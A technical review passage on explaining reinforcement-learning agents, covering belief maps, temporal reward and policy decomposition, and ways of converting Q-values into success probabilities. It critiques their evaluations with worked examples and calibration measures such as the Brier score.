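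The guarantee doesn't hold with deep networks, just as it didn't for drQ. One network estimates the Q-values and another estimates the visits, and each has its own errors. A developer can still compute both sides and measure the difference.

The other obstacle is the size of the maps. The corridor has six state-action pairs, so its maps have 36 entries in total. The standard version of Taxi, a game in which the agent drives a passenger around a small grid, has 500 states and 6 actions, which makes 3,000 pairs and 9 million map entries.

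### Blackjack, cart pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tried belief maps on three standard tasks. In blackjack, the map shows the hands the agent expects to hold if it takes another card. The dealer's visible card doesn't change while the player is deciding, so the expected visits are spread only over the player's possible totals. In Cart Pole, the maps show the states the agent expects while balancing the pole, and those from the deep network are fuzzier. One reviewer wondered whether a reader could learn anything from them except that the agent was behaving reasonably.

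The taxi maps are the easiest to read because colored cells on the grid can show where the agent expects to drive. How to read them depends on the discount factor, which the paper gives as 1 in the main text and as 0.9 for Q-learning in the supplement. A cell that the taxi is certain to cross ten moves later scores 1 with a discount factor of 1 and 0.35 with a discount factor of 0.9, so a faint cell may be one that the taxi is likely to cross, but only after many moves.

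The NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of *What Did You Think Would Happen?* mainly asked what the maps add to a simulation of the agent, which is fairly easy to run. Yau and colleagues compared the two and found cases where the map showed the agent going somewhere it didn't go in simulation. These mismatches are the best argument for the method, since a simulation alone can't reveal that the agent's values are based on a mistaken model of the world. But the reviewer who had asked the question thought Yau and colleagues had shown only that such a case can be engineered. The meta-reviewer also asked for evidence that mismatches arise in realistic settings.

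Another reviewer suggested building an agent with a known goal and checking whether its maps reveal that goal. This would be more convincing than showing only that the maps look sensible.

### One reward at a time

Belief maps show where an agent expects to go, but they don't separate when it will arrive from how likely it is to get there. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which predicts how much reward the agent will get at each of the next $N$ steps, but not which states it will visit.

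In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Direction | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up (chest) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down (coins) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

Both routes earn 4 points before discounting. The drone goes down because the coins come sooner, which can't be seen from the values 3.26 and 3.52 alone. The explanation also shows that this preference comes from the designer's discount factor, since the drone would be indifferent without discounting.

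To learn these predictions, the network outputs $N+1$ numbers for each action. The first $N$ are the discounted rewards for individual steps, and the last is the sum of everything later:

$$x_i = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\gamma^i r_{t+i}\right] \ \text{ for } i < N \qquad\qquad x_N = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{i=N}^{\infty}\gamma^i r_{t+i}\right]$$

After a move, what was two steps away is one step away. The loss uses this fact by shifting the next state's predictions along by one place:

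$$\text{target}_0 = r \qquad \text{target}_i = \gamma\, x_{i-1}(s',a^*) \qquad \text{target}_N = \gamma\,\big[x_{N-1}(s',a^*) + x_N(s',a^*)\big]$$

Suppose the drone moves down and earns no immediate reward. From its new position, the next four rewards are worth 1, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, with nothing after that. Multiplying these values by 0.95 and shifting them one step later gives 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81, which is the second row of the table.

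The targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target, and they all use the same $a^*$, the action with the highest total value. TRD therefore avoids the error of HRA, in which each part's target used the best action for that part alone. Towers and colleagues also tried training the network on the sum alone, but it didn't learn the right vector. This is unsurprising, because any vector with the correct sum would minimize that loss.

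For long tasks, each output can cover several steps. Thirty outputs of one step and six outputs of five steps both reach 30 steps ahead. The second option needs a much smaller network but gives only rough timing. Grouping steps also reduces accuracy, because the target for the first output is then a sum of several recorded rewards, some of which the agent may have earned by exploring or by following an older policy.

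### Retraining Atari agents

Towers and colleagues tested TRD on three Atari games. They took DQN agents that other researchers had trained and used each one as a teacher for a new TRD network, the student. The student first learned from a million of the teacher's recorded steps and then from 4 million steps of its own play, with an extra loss term that pulled its choices toward the teacher's.

| Game | Teacher's score | Student's score |
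|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

These scores are for students that predict 25 separate rewards. Predicting more didn't hurt performance, which surprised the researchers, and they used 40 for their explanations. Training ran at 248 steps per second, about 10% slower than the 274 of an ordinary DQN, partly because the teacher had to run as well.

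The explanations are easy to produce, but they describe the student, a new network that plays about as well as the teacher but may choose differently in any particular state. Retraining therefore can't show why the original agent made a particular move. The students' Q-values ended up close to their teachers', but Q-values are totals, so a student could match them and still get the timing of the rewards wrong.

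In one Space Invaders scene, the student predicted a reward about every eight or nine steps. It predicted the first two with confidence, at 6 and 15 steps ahead, but split the third between steps 23 and 24 and spread the fourth over steps 30 to 40. Both the spacing and the growing uncertainty are plausible, because the player can shoot only at intervals and small delays add up.

An expected reward is a probability only if the reward is either zero or one fixed amount. Towers and colleagues could read their charts this way because the agents trained on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. In a game with rewards of both +1 and −1, an expected reward of 0 could mean that nothing will happen or that a win and a loss are equally likely. Expected rewards for separate steps also don't show whether an event at one step makes an event at another more or less likely. A value of 0.5 at both step 23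 and step 24 might mean that one hit is certain but could come at either step, or that two hits and no hits are equally likely.

The charts also leave out much of the value. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, an agent earning reward at a steady rate forever would get 0.99⁴⁰ = 67% of its Q-value from beyond the fortieth step. TRD includes all of that in its last output, so the total is complete, but the 40 bars may show only a third of the value behind the agent's choice.

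The charts can also compare two actions. In the submarine game Seaquest, the difference between firing and doing nothing showed an early spike in favor of firing and a slightly later spike against it, after which the two predicted futures were the same. The agent apparently expected to fire a moment later anyway. An overall Q-value would show a small preference for firing, but not how little the choice mattered.

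Separate predictions also let researchers draw a saliency map for a single future reward. In one Breakout scene, the prediction of the next reward depended mostly on the ball, and the prediction for 40 steps away mostly on the bricks, as a player might guess. But in a scene from the end of a game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward than for the next one, and the researchers couldn't say why.

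### The probability of an event at each step

People may find "a 40% chance of picking up the passenger in four moves" easier to use than an expected reward. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, predict such probabilities directly. Their method, Temporal Policy Decomposition (TPD), takes any outcome $o$ that can be measured at each step and estimates its expected value $h$ steps ahead:

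$$O_h^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[o(s_h,a_h,s_{h+1}) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

If the outcome is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't, this expected value is the probability of the event at that step. The discounted sum of these values is the general value function for the outcome, so TPD splits a general value function over time, as TRD splits a Q-value. If every possible event has a fixed reward, multiplying each event's probability by its reward and adding the results gives the expected reward at each step.

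TPD stops at a horizon $H$ and drops the rest. For outcomes between −1 and 1, the part it drops is at most

$$\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

With a horizon of 30 steps and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 0.42 out of a possible 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 74 out of a possible 100, and the horizon would have to be 459 steps to bring it below 1. The guarantee is therefore of little use at common discount factors unless the task usually ends before the horizon.

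The predictions come from fixed-horizon learning, a method from *Fixed-Horizon Temporal Difference Methods for Stable Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It learns a separate value $Q_h$ for the total over the next $h$ steps, and each value's target uses the value for a horizon one step shorter:

$$\text{target}_h = o + \gamma\, Q_{h-1}(s',a') \qquad Q_0 = 0$$

The next action $a'$ comes from the policy being explained. No value depends on its own estimate, which removes one cause of the instability that can affect deep Q-learning. Subtracting the value for one horizon from the value for a horizon one step longer gives the prediction for the added step. Without discounting, if the expected number of drop-offs is 0.3 over the next nine steps and 0.7 over the next ten, the probability of a drop-off on the tenth step is 0.4.

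Each TPD update needs only one recorded move, so the data can come from an exploring agent, and TPD can learn about actions that the policy would reject. The probability of an event five steps from now equals the average probability of it four steps after the next state, so a method with a shifted target like TRD's could learn it directly from the same data. Ruggeri and colleagues' claim that learning from such data requires learning the totals first therefore seems too strong.

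They also prove that the values converge under much the same conditions as drQ's. One condition is that the learning rate shrinks over time, but their experiment fixed it at 0.1.

### A taxi that might run out of fuel

Ruggeri and colleagues tested TPD on a modified Taxi game. Every attempt to move uses a unit of fuel, and one in ten fails because of traffic. The taxi gets a reward of 10 for picking up its passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. They trained a policy with Q-learning, then trained a separate predictor for each of six events, including refueling and failure.

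They compared two states that differed only in fuel. With 10 units, the policy was likely to pick up the passenger around steps 4 and 5 and finish at about step 10. With 9 units, it usually refueled first, between steps 4 and 12, and started picking up the passenger only at about step 18. The chart shows that, for these states, the policy's threshold for refueling first lies between 9 and 10 units. The drop-offs in the second case fall between steps 23 and 29, close to the end of the 30-step horizon, so a few more delays would push them off the chart.

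Another example compares moving south, which the policy preferred, with moving east. Going south led to a quick pickup and a drop-off at about step 7, but also a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Traffic could account for this risk, since the chance of at least one delay in six moves is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. Going east meant refueling first, which took longer and, according to the predictions, had a similar risk of failure.

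A passenger would probably want to know about that 50%, but the Q-values would show only that south was better. A developer who saw the chart could decide that a penalty of 100 is too small, or ask why the careful route isn't safer.

The game is small enough to calculate the exact probabilities, so the researchers could measure the errors. The table gives the root mean squared error for the actions the policy chose, and the largest errors for chosen and rejected actions. All errors are expressed as probabilities and based on averages over ten runs.

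| Event | Typical error, chosen actions | Largest error, chosen actions | Largest error, rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop-off | 0.014 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Pickup | 0.010 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Refueling | 0.007 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Running out of fuel | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| Traffic | 0.016 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Moving | 0.022 | 0.28 | 0.78 |

Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the explanations are reliable, and on average they are very accurate. But averages make predictions like these look better than they are, because the probability of a drop-off is zero at most steps, and a predictor that starts at zero gets those steps right without learning anything. The largest errors matter more to someone looking at one decision. For most events, those errors are larger for the actions the agent rejected, and every comparison depends on predictions for rejected actions.

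The errors are also mostly underestimates, because all the values start at zero and predictions for long horizons can't become accurate until those for shorter horizons have. The researchers openly label the missing probability "terminated/unknown" on their charts. Still, underestimates are more dangerous for some events than for others, and they are dangerous in a fuel warning.

### The agent's picture and the likely future

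Suppose someone locks a door between cells 2 and 3 of the delivery robot's corridor after training has finished. The belief map for moving right from cell 1 still has 0.81 for the final move to the desk. In a simulation with the locked door, the robot pushes against it forever, so the discounted visits for "right from cell 2" total 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, compared with 0.9 in the map. The map explains why the robot goes right, but its owner can learn from the simulation that the parcel won't arrive.

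Belief maps and TRD describe what the agent learned to expect. Belief maps come from the same moves and the same choices of next action as the Q-values, so they share many of the agent's mistakes, and the TRD student picks its actions by adding up the numbers on the chart. TPD describes what will happen under the policy. Its predictors start from scratch after the policy is fixed, train for 5 million steps compared with the policy's 500,000, and use a discount factor of 1 where the policy used 0.99. They may well predict the taxi's future more accurately than the agent can, so the line for traffic on a TPD chart is not evidence that the agent has learned anything about traffic itself.

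Chung and colleagues found a case where this difference is measurable. They trained four agents on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, and painted one random empty tile blue, which had no effect on the game. For the two agents that didn't plan with an explicit model of the game, seeing the network's internal activity didn't help predict whether they would step on the tile within five moves. The researchers suspect these agents ignored the tile's color. An outside predictor with a good simulation could still forecast very well whether they would step on it.

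Agents that do plan with a learned model offer more direct evidence of what they expect. MuZero tries out sequences of moves in its model before acting. A predictor that received only the current state and action correctly predicted all of MuZero's next five actions 40% of the time, and 87% of the time when it also received the plan. MuZero can still depart from the plan, because it searches again before every move. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model for another kind of explanation, showing users what the world would have had to look like for the agent to choose differently.

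Simulation predicted the behavior of agents without a planning model even better than MuZero's plans predicted its behavior, as long as the simulated world was accurate. Chung and colleagues then made the models worse by shrinking them, adding random failures to the agent's moves, or blurring its position. Action predictions from simulation generally lost more accuracy than those from plans. A poor simulation can put the agent in states it never saw in training, where it may do things it would never do in the real game.

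A developer can compare a belief map with a simulation to find where they disagree, but can't tell from the disagreement alone which one is wrong. The agent may have learned while a door was open that has since closed, or the simulator may be missing a door that is open now. Running the real robot a few dozen times and counting how often it arrives would show which one is wrong.

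## How does an agent work out its chance of success?

A delivery robot can learn its chance of success during training, without anyone counting its deliveries, because a success probability is a Q-value for a particular reward.

### When a Q-value is a probability

Suppose the robot earns 1 for completing its task and 0 for everything else, the run ends when it succeeds or fails, and there is no discounting. Each run then has a return of either 1 or 0, and the average return is the share of runs that succeed:

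$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = 1 \times P^{\pi}(\text{success} \mid s,a) + 0 \times P^{\pi}(\text{failure} \mid s,a) = P^{\pi}(\text{success} \mid s,a)$$

*Scalable Signal Temporal Logic Guided Reinforcement Learning via Value Function Space Optimization* (He, Liu and Ji, 2024) proves this for the best policy by working backwards from the goal. The chance of success at the goal is 1. Anywhere else, it is the average of the chances in the possible next states, weighted by how likely each state is. The same reasoning holds for any fixed policy, including one that explores.

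Without a discount factor, the averaging rule can have more than one solution. If a robot stands still forever, for example, the rule only requires its chance of success now to equal its chance a moment later, so 0%, 50% and 100% all satisfy it. The right answer is the smallest solution, 0%. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction*, also use the smallest solution for problems such as flying an aircraft to its destination without a collision. A learning agent should therefore probably start its estimates at zero.

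Some goals depend on what happened earlier in the run, such as reaching a target without colliding. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) turns such a goal into an automaton, a machine whose state records the relevant history. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state when the run ends, and the paper proves that the expected reward is again the probability of success.

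### Finishing before the clock stops

A discounted Q-value has a similar meaning. *Reinforcement Learning* interprets the discount factor as a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction ends at the next step. In the three-cell corridor, moving right from cell 1 had a Q-value of 0.81 at $\gamma = 0.9$, although the robot was certain to deliver. If the run had a 10% chance of stopping after each move, the robot would face that risk twice before its final move, and its chance of delivering would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

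A constant discount factor can be read as a fixed risk of stopping at each step, whatever the agent does. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that this can be inaccurate if the risk depends on the state or the action, as it would for a robot whose battery drains faster on a slope.

Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two plans. With a discount factor of 0.9, a plan that is certain to succeed on its 20th move scores 0.9¹⁹ = 0.14, while a plan with a 50% chance of succeeding on its next move scores 0.5. Adalat and colleagues analyze discounting for runs of fixed length and for runs that can end early. If every run has the same length and earns its reward at the end, discounting shrinks all the values by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

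Researchers often use these probabilities in *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, where one agent learns to reach many goals and is given the current goal as input. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, assume that the agent stays at the goal once it arrives and earns 1 on every step there. If $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent is certain to arrive in two moves, its Q-value is 0.9²/(1 − 0.9) = 8.1. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ gives 0.81, the chance that it has arrived by the time the clock stops. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) includes the factor of $1-\gamma$ in the reward and relates the Q-value to discounted visits. If the agent can leave the goal, this Q-value is the chance that the agent is there when the clock stops, so it is low for an agent that passes straight through.

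Some robots use such values to decide what to do. He and colleagues plan the order in which a simulated robot uses four skills, each trained to reach zones of one color. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes SayCan, which combines a language model's estimate of how useful a skill is for an instruction with a value function's estimate of whether the robot can carry out that skill. The researchers had to rescale the values for picking up objects, using the levels they typically saw for impossible and successful skills.

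### Three methods for one robot

Most designers add penalties, bonuses and discounting, so their agents' Q-values aren't success probabilities. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes three methods for working out such an agent's chance of success.

The main test used a simulated robot that starts in room 0 and has to reach a table in room 5. Two symmetric routes lead there through four other rooms, each with an exit that ends the run in failure. The robot can go left, go right or stay where it is. It earns 1 for reaching the table and loses 1 for leaving through an exit. Even without discounting, a robot with success probability $p$ would have a Q-value of $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$, so a 60% chance would appear as 0.2.

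The *memory-based* method counts. The robot records every state and action in a run, and if the run succeeds, it adds one success for each entry in the record. Its estimate is

$$P_s(s,a) = \frac{T_s(s,a)}{T_t(s,a)}$$

where $T_t$ is how often the robot has taken the action in that state, and $T_s$ is how many of those times came in successful runs. The estimate gives old runs as much weight as new ones. If a robot fails in its first 100 runs and succeeds in the next 200, its estimate for an action it takes once per run is 67%, even if it now succeeds every time.

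The *learning-based* method keeps a second table beside the Q-values and updates it after every move:

$$P_{\text{new}}(s,a) = P_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\varphi + P_{\text{old}}(s',a') - P_{\text{old}}(s,a)\big]$$

The success flag $\varphi$ is 1 when the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. This update is SARSA with $\varphi$ in place of the reward and no discount factor, so it estimates the probability in the identity above. With the learning rate of 0.3 that Cruz and colleagues used, the estimate for the final move to the table rises from 0 to 0.3 after one success and 0.51 after two. The estimate for the move before it stays at 0 after the first success and reaches 0.09 after the second. The estimates therefore start too low, but early failures gradually lose their influence on them, whereas the memory-based method keeps counting every failure.

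The *introspection-based* method converts the Q-value directly. It assumes that the robot will receive a single reward $R$ after $n$ steps of discounting, so that $Q \approx R\gamma^n$, and solves for the distance:

$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{R}$$

It then converts this distance into a probability:

$$\hat{P}_s = (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1. The parameter $\sigma$ is the chance that a move doesn't go as intended. When $\sigma = 0$, a Q-value equal to the full reward gives a 100% chance of success, a Q-value of a tenth of the reward gives 50%, and a Q-value of a hundredth gives 0%. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (Cruz, Young and colleagues, 2022), a Q-value of 0.621 becomes 89.7%.

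The distance is derived from the assumption about rewards, but the formula that converts it to a probability is not. Cruz and colleagues chose the formula's logarithm, factor of one half and added 1 to give plausible values and fit the behavior of the other two methods. The formula therefore gives longer routes a lower chance of success.

The methods also differ in the memory they need. Here $s$ is the number of states, $a$ the number of actions, $l$ the average length of a run and $n$ the number of runs.

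| Method | Source of the estimate | Extra memory, according to Cruz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-based | Counts from past runs | $O(s \times a \times l \times n)$ |
| Learning-based | A second learned table | $O(s \times a)$ |
| Introspection-based | The existing Q-value | $O(1)$ |

The memory requirement given for the memory-based method looks too high. The published algorithm clears its record at the start of each run and keeps only two tables of counts, so it needs about as much memory as two learned tables plus a record of one run. Like a table of Q-values, it can't handle camera images.

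### How closely the methods agreed

Cruz and colleagues trained 20 agents for 300 runs each and averaged the results. After 50 runs, the memory-based chances of success from room 0 were 48.09% for going left, 70.46% for going right and 64.24% for staying. The robot could explain that it went right because that action had the highest chance of success. But the two routes are symmetric, so the 22-point gap between left and right reflects only what the agents had happened to learn by then. By the end of training, the three actions had similar chances.

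In a second version, each move had a 90% chance of going as intended. This time the agents favored the left route after 50 runs, with 68.99% for left, 51.02% for right and 58.65% for staying. Again the differences mostly disappeared with more training.

The researchers used the memory-based estimates as the baseline for the other two methods and added random noise to the baseline as a control. The table shows the mean squared errors from room 0, with probabilities measured from 0 to 1.

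| Estimate | Reliable moves: left, right, stay | Unreliable moves: left, right, stay |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-based | 0.0117, 0.0110, 0.0178 | 0.0153, 0.0171, 0.0161 |
| Introspection-based | 0.0095, 0.0065, 0.0083 | 0.0058, 0.0068, 0.0045 |
| Baseline with noise | 0.0187, 0.0245, 0.0226 | 0.0271, 0.0166, 0.0218 |

A mean squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points, so the methods agreed only roughly. When moves were unreliable, the learning-based estimates for going right were slightly further from the baseline than the noisy control was.

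Cruz and colleagues conclude that both methods are plausible replacements for counting, and that introspection comes closest to it while using the least memory. The evidence is weaker than it seems, because they designed the introspection formula to fit the behavior of the other methods, so it should fit well on a task like this. They also report high correlations between the methods, but all the estimates rise as the robot learns, which would produce a correlation anyway. And since counting includes old failures, a method that tracks the robot's current ability more closely could score worse.

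Room 0 is also an easy test for a comparison, because no action there is much better than another. An appendix gives the estimates for room 1 after training with unreliable moves. In that room, going right leads toward the table and going left leads out of the level.

| Move from room 1 | Q-value | Memory-based | Learning-based | Introspection-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.82 | 86.91% | 93.75% | 85.93% |
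| Left | 0.12 | 4.76% | 14.60% | 22.67% |

All three methods rank the moves correctly. But a robot that goes left will leave the level at least 90% of the time, so its chance of success can't be more than 10%, and only the memory-based estimate is within that limit. The learning-based estimate may be too high because a learning rate of 0.3 gives a lot of weight to a single lucky slip, and because a trained robot rarely goes left and so has few chances to correct the estimate.

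### Sorting objects from camera images

The third test used a simulated robot arm that sorts six objects onto two tables. A deep Q-network takes a camera image of 64 by 64 pixels and estimates the values of grabbing, dropping, moving left and moving right. The arm receives a reward of 0.4 for each of the first five correctly placed objects and 1 for the last, for a total of 3. Placing an object on the wrong table brings a penalty of 1 and ends the run.

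Cruz and colleagues applied only the introspection-based method here, averaging over 10 agents. During training, the Q-value of grabbing an object from the starting position rose from about 0.25 to 0.45, and the action's estimated chance of success rose from about 50% to 60%. The researchers didn't compare these figures with how often the arm finished the job, although they could have counted completed runs by first action without a table of states. With this reward, the formula would give even a flawless arm that sorted one object every three moves only about a 79% chance of success.

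### From a number to a sentence

The explanations are template sentences with the numbers filled in. If a user asks why the arm didn't move left, the answer can be that grabbing an object has a 59% chance of leading to everything being sorted, compared with 38% for moving left. Cruz and colleagues wrote the sentences themselves because their system didn't yet generate them.

Some explanations describe only the chosen action, and others compare it with an alternative. In an example from the 2022 paper, a robot on a small island went south, and someone asks why it didn't go east. The technical answer is that east has a Q-value of −0.998 and south has 0.181. An answer that is much easier to follow is that going east has a 0% chance of reaching the goal and going south has a 73.6% chance.

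Both versions use the word "because", but the robot in the six rooms chose its actions using Q-values and would have acted the same way without any success estimates.

### Subtasks and missions

A long task may need more than one probability. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues, 2022) applied the memory-based method to a spaceship on a grid of 100 cells. The ship must escape from a corner surrounded by black holes, then collect a shield, and then fly home through a wormhole, which destroys the ship if it enters without the shield.

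The researchers trained each subtask separately, for 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 runs, and kept a table of success probabilities for each one. The ship's move down in the corner can be explained by its 60% chance of escaping, compared with 25% for going left. These probabilities are low partly because the ship acted at random on most of its training moves. A trained ship following its best route would avoid the black holes every time.

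A user may also want to know how a move affects the whole mission. Muñoz and colleagues answered this by averaging the three tables, cell by cell, but an average can't give the chance of completing three steps in a row. Each subtask ends in the cell where the next one begins, so the chance of completing the mission from the first subtask is a product:

$$P_{\text{mission}}(s,a) = P_{\text{escape}}(s,a) \times P_{\text{shield}} \times P_{\text{wormhole}}$$

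The last two factors are the chances of completing those subtasks from their starting cells. If those chances were 90% and 80%, a move with a 60% chance of escape would have a 43% chance of leading to a completed mission.

The averaged table also has only one entry for each cell and move, whether or not the ship is carrying the shield. Flying into the wormhole from the cell beside it succeeds 100% of the time with the shield and 0% without it, so no single number can be right in both cases. Muñoz and colleagues consider it sensible that the mission table has no 100% entry, since the ship might not have the shield. But adding the shield to the ship's state would give the table separate entries for the two cases.

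### Tasks without a table or an ending

Some tasks have no final reward to put in the introspection formula. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) replaced it with the largest reward available in a single step, and tested this on Space Invaders with nine agents. After 50 million training steps, the average Q-values at the start of the game ranged from 6.85 to 7.15, and the estimated chances of success from 67.8% to 68.8%. The researchers acknowledge that numbers this similar make it hard to explain why the agent chose one action over another, and suggest that the agent can probably recover from any first move.

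The calculated chance of success depends heavily on the largest reward used in the formula. The reported percentages match the formula if that reward is 30 points, for an alien in the top row. The game also has a bonus ship worth 200 points, and using that value instead would give about 27% for the same Q-values.

Negative Q-values cause another problem, because they have no logarithm. Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, rescale them first:

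$$Q_{\text{norm}}(s,a) = \frac{\big(Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}\big)(R-b)}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

Here $Q_{\min}$ and $Q_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values observed in that state for any action, and $b$ is a small constant. In their simulation, a drone searched for a mailbox in a square 40 meters wide. Near one corner, it could explain that it moved left because moving left had a 97% chance of success, compared with 88% for moving right.

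Schroeter and colleagues acknowledge that this rescaling gives the highest observed Q-value a chance of success of nearly 100%, however badly the drone has learned the task. They also tested a version in which a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one. That task has no end, so the percentages are hard to interpret without a deadline or some other definition of success.

In *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested the learning-based method with a neural network in place of its table. The agent played a car-racing game with 12 actions. With the success flag and no discounting, the network produced values outside the range 0 to 1. They added an output layer that forces every value into that range, but the estimate then stayed at 0.6 throughout training.

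They eventually went back to the ordinary reward and discount factor, keeping the new output layer. The network's estimates rose to about 75% after 500 runs, while a rescaled version of the introspection formula gave about 62%. The new network now learns a Q-value limited to between 0 and 1 instead of a success probability, so its 75% shouldn't be read as the chance of finishing a lap. Portugal and colleagues suggest that the network gives the better estimate in simple tasks, but they didn't compare either number with the share of laps the car completed. Running the second network barely changed processor use but raised total memory use, summed over five stages of training, from 48.48 to 51.66 gigabytes.

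Adalat and colleagues estimate each agent's chance of success by counting successes instead of relying on a learned value. They train several agents at once, using a 0-or-1 reward at the end of each run, and then fix the agents' policies. They run the fixed policies again, count the successes and calculate a range that should contain the true probability. This gives the chance of success from the start of a run. Comparing two actions partway through a run would require a separate batch of runs for each action, starting from the same state.

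## Can a stated chance of success be trusted?

If a robot's display gives an 80% chance of delivery on a hundred occasions, the robot should deliver on about 80 of them. This property is called *calibration*. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, write it as

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c$$

where $C$ is the stated chance and $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails.

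Calibration alone is a weak requirement. Take a robot that delivers on 90% of its trips through a quiet corridor and 50% of its trips through a crowded lobby, and uses each route equally often. A display that always reads 70% is perfectly calibrated, but it gives no reason to prefer the corridor. The *Brier score* penalizes this lack of information. It is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome over $N$ runs, so lower is better:

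$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a display that always reads 50% scores 0.25.

| Display | Corridor | Lobby | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the average | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| True chances | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Ten points too high | 100% | 60% | 0.18 |

Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split the score into two parts:

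$$BS = \mathbb{E}\big[(F - \eta)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\eta(1-\eta)\big]$$

Here $F$ is the forecast and $\eta$ is the share of runs that succeed when the display gives that forecast. The first part measures miscalibration, and the second measures the uncertainty that remains once we know the forecast. The overconfident display scores 0.01 + 0.17 = 0.18. It still scores better than the calibrated average because it distinguishes the two routes.

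Another common measure, the *expected calibration error*, is the average gap between forecast and success rate across groups of runs with similar forecasts. The display that always reads 70% has a perfect score of 0.

Calibration is harder to check for actions that the agent rejects. To test the stated 38% chance of success for moving left, someone would have to make the sorting arm move left many times and count how often it still finished the job.

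### Distance mistaken for probability

Cruz and colleagues' introspection-based method converts a Q-value into a percentage with a logarithm. If a plan earns its full reward with probability $p$ after $n$ steps of discounting, and otherwise earns nothing, the formula for reliable moves becomes

$$\hat{P}_s = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10} p + \tfrac{n}{2}\log_{10}\gamma$$

A chance of success should depend only on $p$. The last term makes it depend on distance and on the designer's discount factor as well. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the results are:

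| Plan | Q-value | True chance | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success after 20 steps of discounting | 0.12 | 100% | 54% |
| Even chance on the next move | 0.5 | 50% | 85% |
| Certain success after 44 steps of discounting | 0.01 | 100% | 0% |

The formula ranks the gamble above the certain plan. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first plan would score 96% for the same route.

Penalties cause more problems. In the six-room task, where failure subtracts 1 point, an action with an immediate chance $p$ of success has a Q-value of $2p-1$. The formula gives 85% for a true chance of 75%, and 50% for a true chance of 55%. It can't be used when the chance is 50% or less, because the Q-value is then zero or negative. A program that reports 0% in these cases will do so even for a robot with a 45% chance of success.

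Cruz and colleagues also tried the explanations on a physical robot with one user. The stated chance of reaching the table was 95.8% from the starting room and 100% from the room next to the table. The method calculated these figures from Q-values, and it would give a lower figure for the longer trip even if the robot never failed.

Even correct probabilities may not explain the agent's choice. For the first two plans in the table, an accurate display would show 100% and 50%, but the agent would choose the 50% plan because it discounts delay. In many tasks, the plan with the highest Q-value is also the most likely to succeed, so this mismatch is easy to miss.

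### Which policy the number describes

An action's probability of success depends on the policy the robot follows afterwards. Estimates based on counts from training include moves the robot made while it was still exploring, so they can make the worse of two actions look more likely to succeed.

Suppose exploration gives each move a 5% chance of ending the run. After its first move, the robot can take a long, safe route that needs ten more moves, or a short route that needs two more but has a door that is locked 20% of the time.

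| Route | Counted during training | With exploration off |
|---|---|---|
| Long and safe | 0.95¹⁰ = 60% | 100% |
| Short, with the door | 0.95² × 0.8 = 72% | 80% |

The counts favor the short route only because it gives the robot fewer chances to make a random mistake. The learning-based method is a form of SARSA, so it has the same bias.

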